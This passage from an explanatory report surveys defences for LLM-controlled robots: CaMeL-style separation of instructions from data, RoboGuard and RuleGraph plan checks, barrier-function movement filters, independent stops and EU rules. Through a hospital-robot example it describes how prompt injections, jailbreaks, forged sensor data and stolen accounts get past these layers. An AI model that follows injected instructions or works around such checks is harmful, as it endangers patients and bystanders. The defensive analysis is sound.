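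Attacks by Kurakin's teams succeeded on a third of the tasks even against the most resistant model they targeted. A robot's designer therefore has to assume that the planner will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

### Limits on what a stranger's text can trigger

A malicious notice does little harm if it can't add steps to the robot's plan. CaMeL (2025), a design from Google DeepMind, tries to prevent such additions by dividing an agent's work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads outside material but has no tools and can only return a piece of information, such as a name or a number. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the steps and stores this information without showing it to the privileged model.

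Suppose the nurse asks the hospital robot for two bags of saline. The privileged model writes a program to drive to the stockroom, get the saline's shelf number from the quarantined model, pick up two bags and return. On the way, the robot passes the notice that redirects all saline to the loading dock. The notice may mislead the quarantined model, but the program uses that model only to get a shelf number and contains no trip to the loading dock.

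The attacker might still corrupt the shelf number. CaMeL therefore attaches a tag to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool use, a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the action. The hospital could require destinations to come from the nurse's request or its own map, never from a sign.

Some tasks can't be done under such a policy. If the nurse says to take a parcel to the address on its label, whoever wrote the label chooses the destination. An attacker can also influence choices that are already in the program. If the program sends the robot to a second stockroom when the first is empty, a false "out of stock" sign can send it there. CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it doesn't stop a jailbreak by someone who is allowed to give the robot orders.

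*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents that handled email, banking, travel and similar tasks, using 949 injection cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks had succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks came from a fixed set, and an attacker who adapted might do better.

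The few attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. In a hospital, for example, a scheduling agent might summarise an email and send the summary to the robot's planner. Even if both agents use CaMeL correctly, the planner treats the scheduling agent as its user, so it would trust an instruction hidden in the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that contains outside data. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

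Implementing only part of the design may give much less protection. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark unrelated to the backdoor method of the same name, tested a simplified gate that applied CaMeL-style policies to an agent's commands but left out CaMeL's separate models. The gate barely changed the attack success rate.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. In another of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before the tools return anything. CaMeL should therefore work better when a robot travels to a familiar stockroom than when it searches an unfamiliar room.

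On a robot, the timing of the checks matters too. CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the relevant step, so a blocked robot could stop partway through a task, for example in a corridor with a bag in its hand. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a nurse to confirm the request before the robot opens the drug cabinet.

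### Checking the plan before the robot moves

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which has three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model turns these rules into specific restrictions for the robot's surroundings. It receives a map of nearby places and objects and a list of the robot's functions, but never the user's messages, so a jailbreak aimed at the robot's planner doesn't reach it.

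The model writes the restrictions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. If the isolation ward is off limits, the restriction is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{isolation ward})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". A conventional program then goes through the planner's proposed steps and tests whether they satisfy all the restrictions together. If they do, the robot may start. If they don't, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that does, keeping as much of the original as the restrictions allow.

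This second stage comes with a mathematical proof that the final plan will always satisfy the restrictions. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right restrictions or whether the map is accurate.

Ravichandran and colleagues did find the large fall in unsafe plans that has made RoboGuard well known, from 92.3% to 2.3% of trials with RoboPAIR's prompts. Those prompts had been written for the planner alone. Two later studies by other researchers found higher rates:

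| Test of RoboGuard | Attack success rate without it | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Ravichandran, attacker with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Ravichandran, real wheeled robot | 100% | 0% |
| Taheri, the original benchmark | 98.57% | 5.71% |
| Taheri, attacker with access to RoboGuard's decisions | Not tested | 10.00% |
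| Taheri, long and mostly mixed requests | 100% | 9.28% |
| Wang, household tasks | 47.74% | 23.85% |

The rates are shares of test trials, but the studies used different requests and defined success differently. The test on the real robot used only 35 harmful prompts, with each of seven tasks worded five ways.

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a mistake in the restrictions. One request was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The language model wrote a restriction against switching the oven *off*. The conventional program enforced that restriction correctly, which let the dangerous plan through.

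Their own system, RuleGraph, splits a request into parts, drops the harmful ones and checks the remaining plan against each rule separately before combining the results. No attack succeeded in either of their test sets. In one set of 97 requests, most of which mixed harmless and harmful parts, RuleGraph handled 83.51% correctly, compared with 16.49% for RoboGuard, which could not separate the two. But a system that failed to stop attacks 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping every attack in a set that small.

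*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six checking systems in a simulated home, counting an attack as successful only if the harmful result occurred in the simulation. RoboGuard halved the rate of successful attacks, a much smaller effect than in its original study. This may be because the hazards in the simulated home included fires, electric shocks and poisoning, whereas RoboGuard's designers had tested it on a robot that mainly drove around and inspected things.

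RoboGuard reportedly intervened in only about 18% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 24-percentage-point drop in the rate of harm. Even if every intervention had prevented harm, the interventions would explain only about 18 of those points. The count may have missed some plans that RoboGuard rewrote, or the results may have varied between runs.

The most protective of the six systems, RoboSafe, cut harmful outcomes to 5.75% but also blocked 91% of safe requests. With RoboSafe running, the robot completed 11.33% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 64.77% without any check. The filter model Llama Guard did better overall when it checked only the wording of the request, allowing harm in 20.10% of attacks and blocking 2.68% of safe requests. It missed more attacks when it was also given the camera image, possibly because a picture of an ordinary kitchen made a dangerous request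 seem harmless.

Like PROTEA, none of these checks can protect a robot that produces no written plan.

### A filter on movement

A movement filter doesn't need a written plan. It sits between the AI and the motors and changes any command that would bring the robot too close to something. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

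$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how cautious the filter is. As $h$ gets closer to zero, the robot may approach the edge only more and more slowly. If the AI's command $u_{\text{AI}}$ breaks this limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command $u$ that doesn't:

$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

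Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them, then $h = d - 0.5$. Driving towards the person at speed $v$ makes $h$ fall at the same speed, so the limit becomes

$$v \le \alpha(d-0.5)$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from two metres away and up to 0.5 m/s from one metre away. At half a metre, it must stop regardless of the planner's commands.

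This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but a real one needs time to react and brake. If it travels at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $\tau$ and brakes at a rate $a$, it stops within

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², that is

$$1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 0.86 \text{ metres}$$

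The robot needs more room if the person is moving. It takes 0.95 seconds to stop, and somebody walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.43 metres in that time. The filter would have to start braking when they were about 2.3 metres apart.

Taheri and colleagues describe VLSA, which applies this method to AI-controlled arms. It treats the robot's hand and each obstacle as simple rounded shapes and corrects a vision-language-action model's command only when a collision is imminent. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that calculates everywhere the robot could end up after an action and rejects the action if any of those places is unsafe.

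All these filters depend on correct measurements. Suppose a person is 0.6 metres away, but an attacker on the camera network makes the distance appear to be 3 metres. The filter calculates that the robot has more than 2 metres to spare and lets it continue at 1.5 m/s. The robot then hits the person at full speed, although the formula and the program both worked as designed.

A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't corrupt it the same way. Two cameras on one network would probably both give false readings. A laser scanner wired directly to the motors' power supply would still measure 0.6 metres, and it would have triggered a stop before the robot got that close. An attacker in the room with the right equipment might be able to fool the scanner too, but one working only over the network could not. Liu and colleagues found that defence research concentrates on checking actions, while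 the integrity of the robot's estimate of the world has had comparatively little attention. Many of the action checks depend on that estimate.

A simple safety filter measures only the robot's distance from people, so it would let the robot pour bleach into a cup as long as the robot didn't bump into anybody.

### Stops and limits outside the AI's reach

An independent safety stop has its own sensors and wiring. An attacker would usually need physical access to the robot to override it, unless the maker has connected the stop's settings to the network.

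A fixed speed limit reduces the harm if the stop comes too late. Suppose the hospital robot weighs 80 kg. Its energy of movement is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

which gives 90 joules at 1.5 m/s and 2.5 joules at 0.25 m/s, a speed limit long used for industrial robots when somebody guides them by hand. A sixth of the speed means one thirty-sixth of the energy. The stopping distance also shrinks, from 0.86 metres to about seven centimetres.

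Makers can also limit force, by using weak motors or a drive that gives way under load. But a force limit chosen for handling bags of saline doesn't make the arm safe with a scalpel, because a sharp object concentrates the force on a small area. If an arm pushes with 50 newtons, the tip of a knife, with a contact area of about one square millimetre, exerts 1,000 times the pressure of a rubber gripper pad with an area of ten square centimetres.

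Stopping can also cause harm. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby, and an arm without brakes may drop its load. Scanners also have blind spots. Many measure distances only in a single horizontal plane near the floor, so they detect a person's legs but not the head of someone leaning in under the robot's arm.

The layer also fails if it isn't independent. The Unitree Go2's planner, for example, could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance. A buyer can check for this by asking whether any command from the planner, the app or the cloud can change the speed limit or disable the stop.

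### Updates, keys and messages

Other defences make the robot's software harder to take over. The maker can sign each update with a secret key, and the robot installs the update only if the signature is valid. An intruder who controls the download server can't alter a signed update without invalidating its signature. But the robot would still accept a malicious update if an attacker stole the key or added malicious code before the maker signed the update. An attacker might also send a genuine old version with a known flaw, so the robot should refuse to install anything older than its current version.

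Each robot also needs its own key, and the server must check what that key is allowed to do, as the lawnmower and Shark cases showed.

Inside the robot, ROS 2 can require programs to prove their identity, encrypt their messages and use only permitted channels. A hacked camera program would then be unable to send movement commands. However, these protections are off by default and have known weaknesses. In common versions, programs send their lists of permissions unencrypted when they first connect, so an eavesdropper can learn which program controls the motors. Permissions are also hard to withdraw, because the old signed list usually remains valid until it expires.

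A valid signature also proves only who sent a message. If an attacker has hijacked the planner, its dangerous commands carry the right signature.

### Three attacks on the hospital robot

These layers protect against different things, so how well the robot holds up depends on where the attacker gets in.

| Layer | A notice hijacks the planner | An intruder forges camera images | An intruder steals the hospital's cloud account |
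|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outside text | Holds if signs can't supply a destination | Blocks new steps, but not false information | Fails, because the intruder counts as the user |
| Plan check | May stop a collision, but probably not a wrong delivery | Fails if its map comes from the cameras | Holds if the account can't change its rules |
| Movement filter | Stops a collision, but not a wrong delivery | Fails if its distances come from the cameras | Holds if the account can't change its settings |
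| Independent stop and speed limit | Hold against a collision, but not a wrong delivery | Hold | Hold against a collision |
| Signed updates, keys and messages | Don't help | Hold unless the intruder has a camera's key | Block altered updates if the signing key is elsewhere |

The notice is the least dangerous to bystanders because it doesn't weaken the scanner or the filter. The patient waiting for saline is at more risk than anyone in the corridor. The best protection for that patient is a procedure in which the robot reports each delivery, and a nurse who doesn't receive the saline within ten minutes fetches it in person.

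The forged images are worse because they can defeat several layers at once. Suppose the plan check and the movement filter each miss 1% of dangerous commands. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same command only 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that in 0.5% of attacks the intruder manages to forge the images that both of them use. The chance that both fail becomes

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0051$$

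or about 0.5%, roughly 50 times as high. These rates are invented, but they show why adding another check that uses the same cameras would achieve very little.

An intruder who steals a fleet's cloud account could order every robot to park in front of a fire door, and each robot would get there at a legal speed and without touching anybody. A plan check with a rule against blocking exits might stop this, provided the check runs on the robot and the intruder can't use the account to edit the rule. Requiring a second person to approve any order to the whole fleet would also help. Staff need a way to move a stopped robot by hand, since the intruder may have locked them out of the app.

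### The cost in time and money

Plan checks built on large models are slow. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RoboGuard added 7.59 seconds per task and RoboSafe 22.81 seconds, while Llama Guard took less than a second and a system of simple fixed rules took almost no time. A nurse would hardly notice an eight-second delay before a robot sets off, but a robot already moving at 1.5 m/s would travel more than 11 metres during RoboGuard's check, so fast movements need a simpler filter. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because its model has to write longer programs.

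Driving slowly adds more time than any of these checks. A robot takes 40 seconds to travel a 60-metre corridor at 1.5 m/s and four minutes at 0.25 m/s. A scanner that slows the robot only when people are near avoids most of that delay.

The software is cheap to run. RoboGuard used about 4,330 tokens per check, so at an assumed $2 per million tokens, checking 100 deliveries a day would cost less than a dollar a day. A safety-rated laser scanner often costs thousands of dollars, which is affordable on a hospital robot but not on a household vacuum. The vacuum is light and slow enough not to need one.

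### What the rules require, and from when

ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on contact between robots and people, and added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It doesn't cover medical robots, consumer products or service robots in public places, so the hospital robot's maker would probably use another standard, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

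Two European Union laws have more force. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to another device or a network, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That includes nearly all the robots described here. The act excludes products made only for military use and those with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these duties apply to products of any age, even after the maker has stopped supporting them.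 Most published robot flaws are exempt because only researchers have found them and nobody has exploited them.

The rest of the act, including the duty to design and maintain products securely, mostly applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them.

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including industrial arms and probably the hospital robot, but excludes many household appliances, such as robot vacuums. It counts software as a possible safety component and requires machines to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to make them dangerous. Machines will also have to identify the software they need to run safely and record every change to it, including authorised ones, according to *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento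 de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas. In January 2026, industry groups asked for the cybersecurity provisions to be delayed (CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026), but lawmakers kept the January 2027 start date when they amended the regulation that July.

Since the July amendment, AI safety parts in machines, such as a vision system that detects people, no longer fall directly under the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protections unsettled for two years. Their example is a forklift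 that never brakes because its AI fails to recognise a colleague, and that leaves no record of what went wrong. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't replace protections missing from the law. EUROGIP stresses that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply. The forklift's maker would therefore still have to make it safe, but the detailed AI-specific duties would come later.

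A hospital that buys a robot in December 2026 gets little protection from the new rules beyond the reporting duties. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, notes that countries must let dealers keep selling machines that were on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. Until newer models arrive, the hospital's purchase contract is the best place to require a separately wired scanner and a speed limit that no one can change through an online account.
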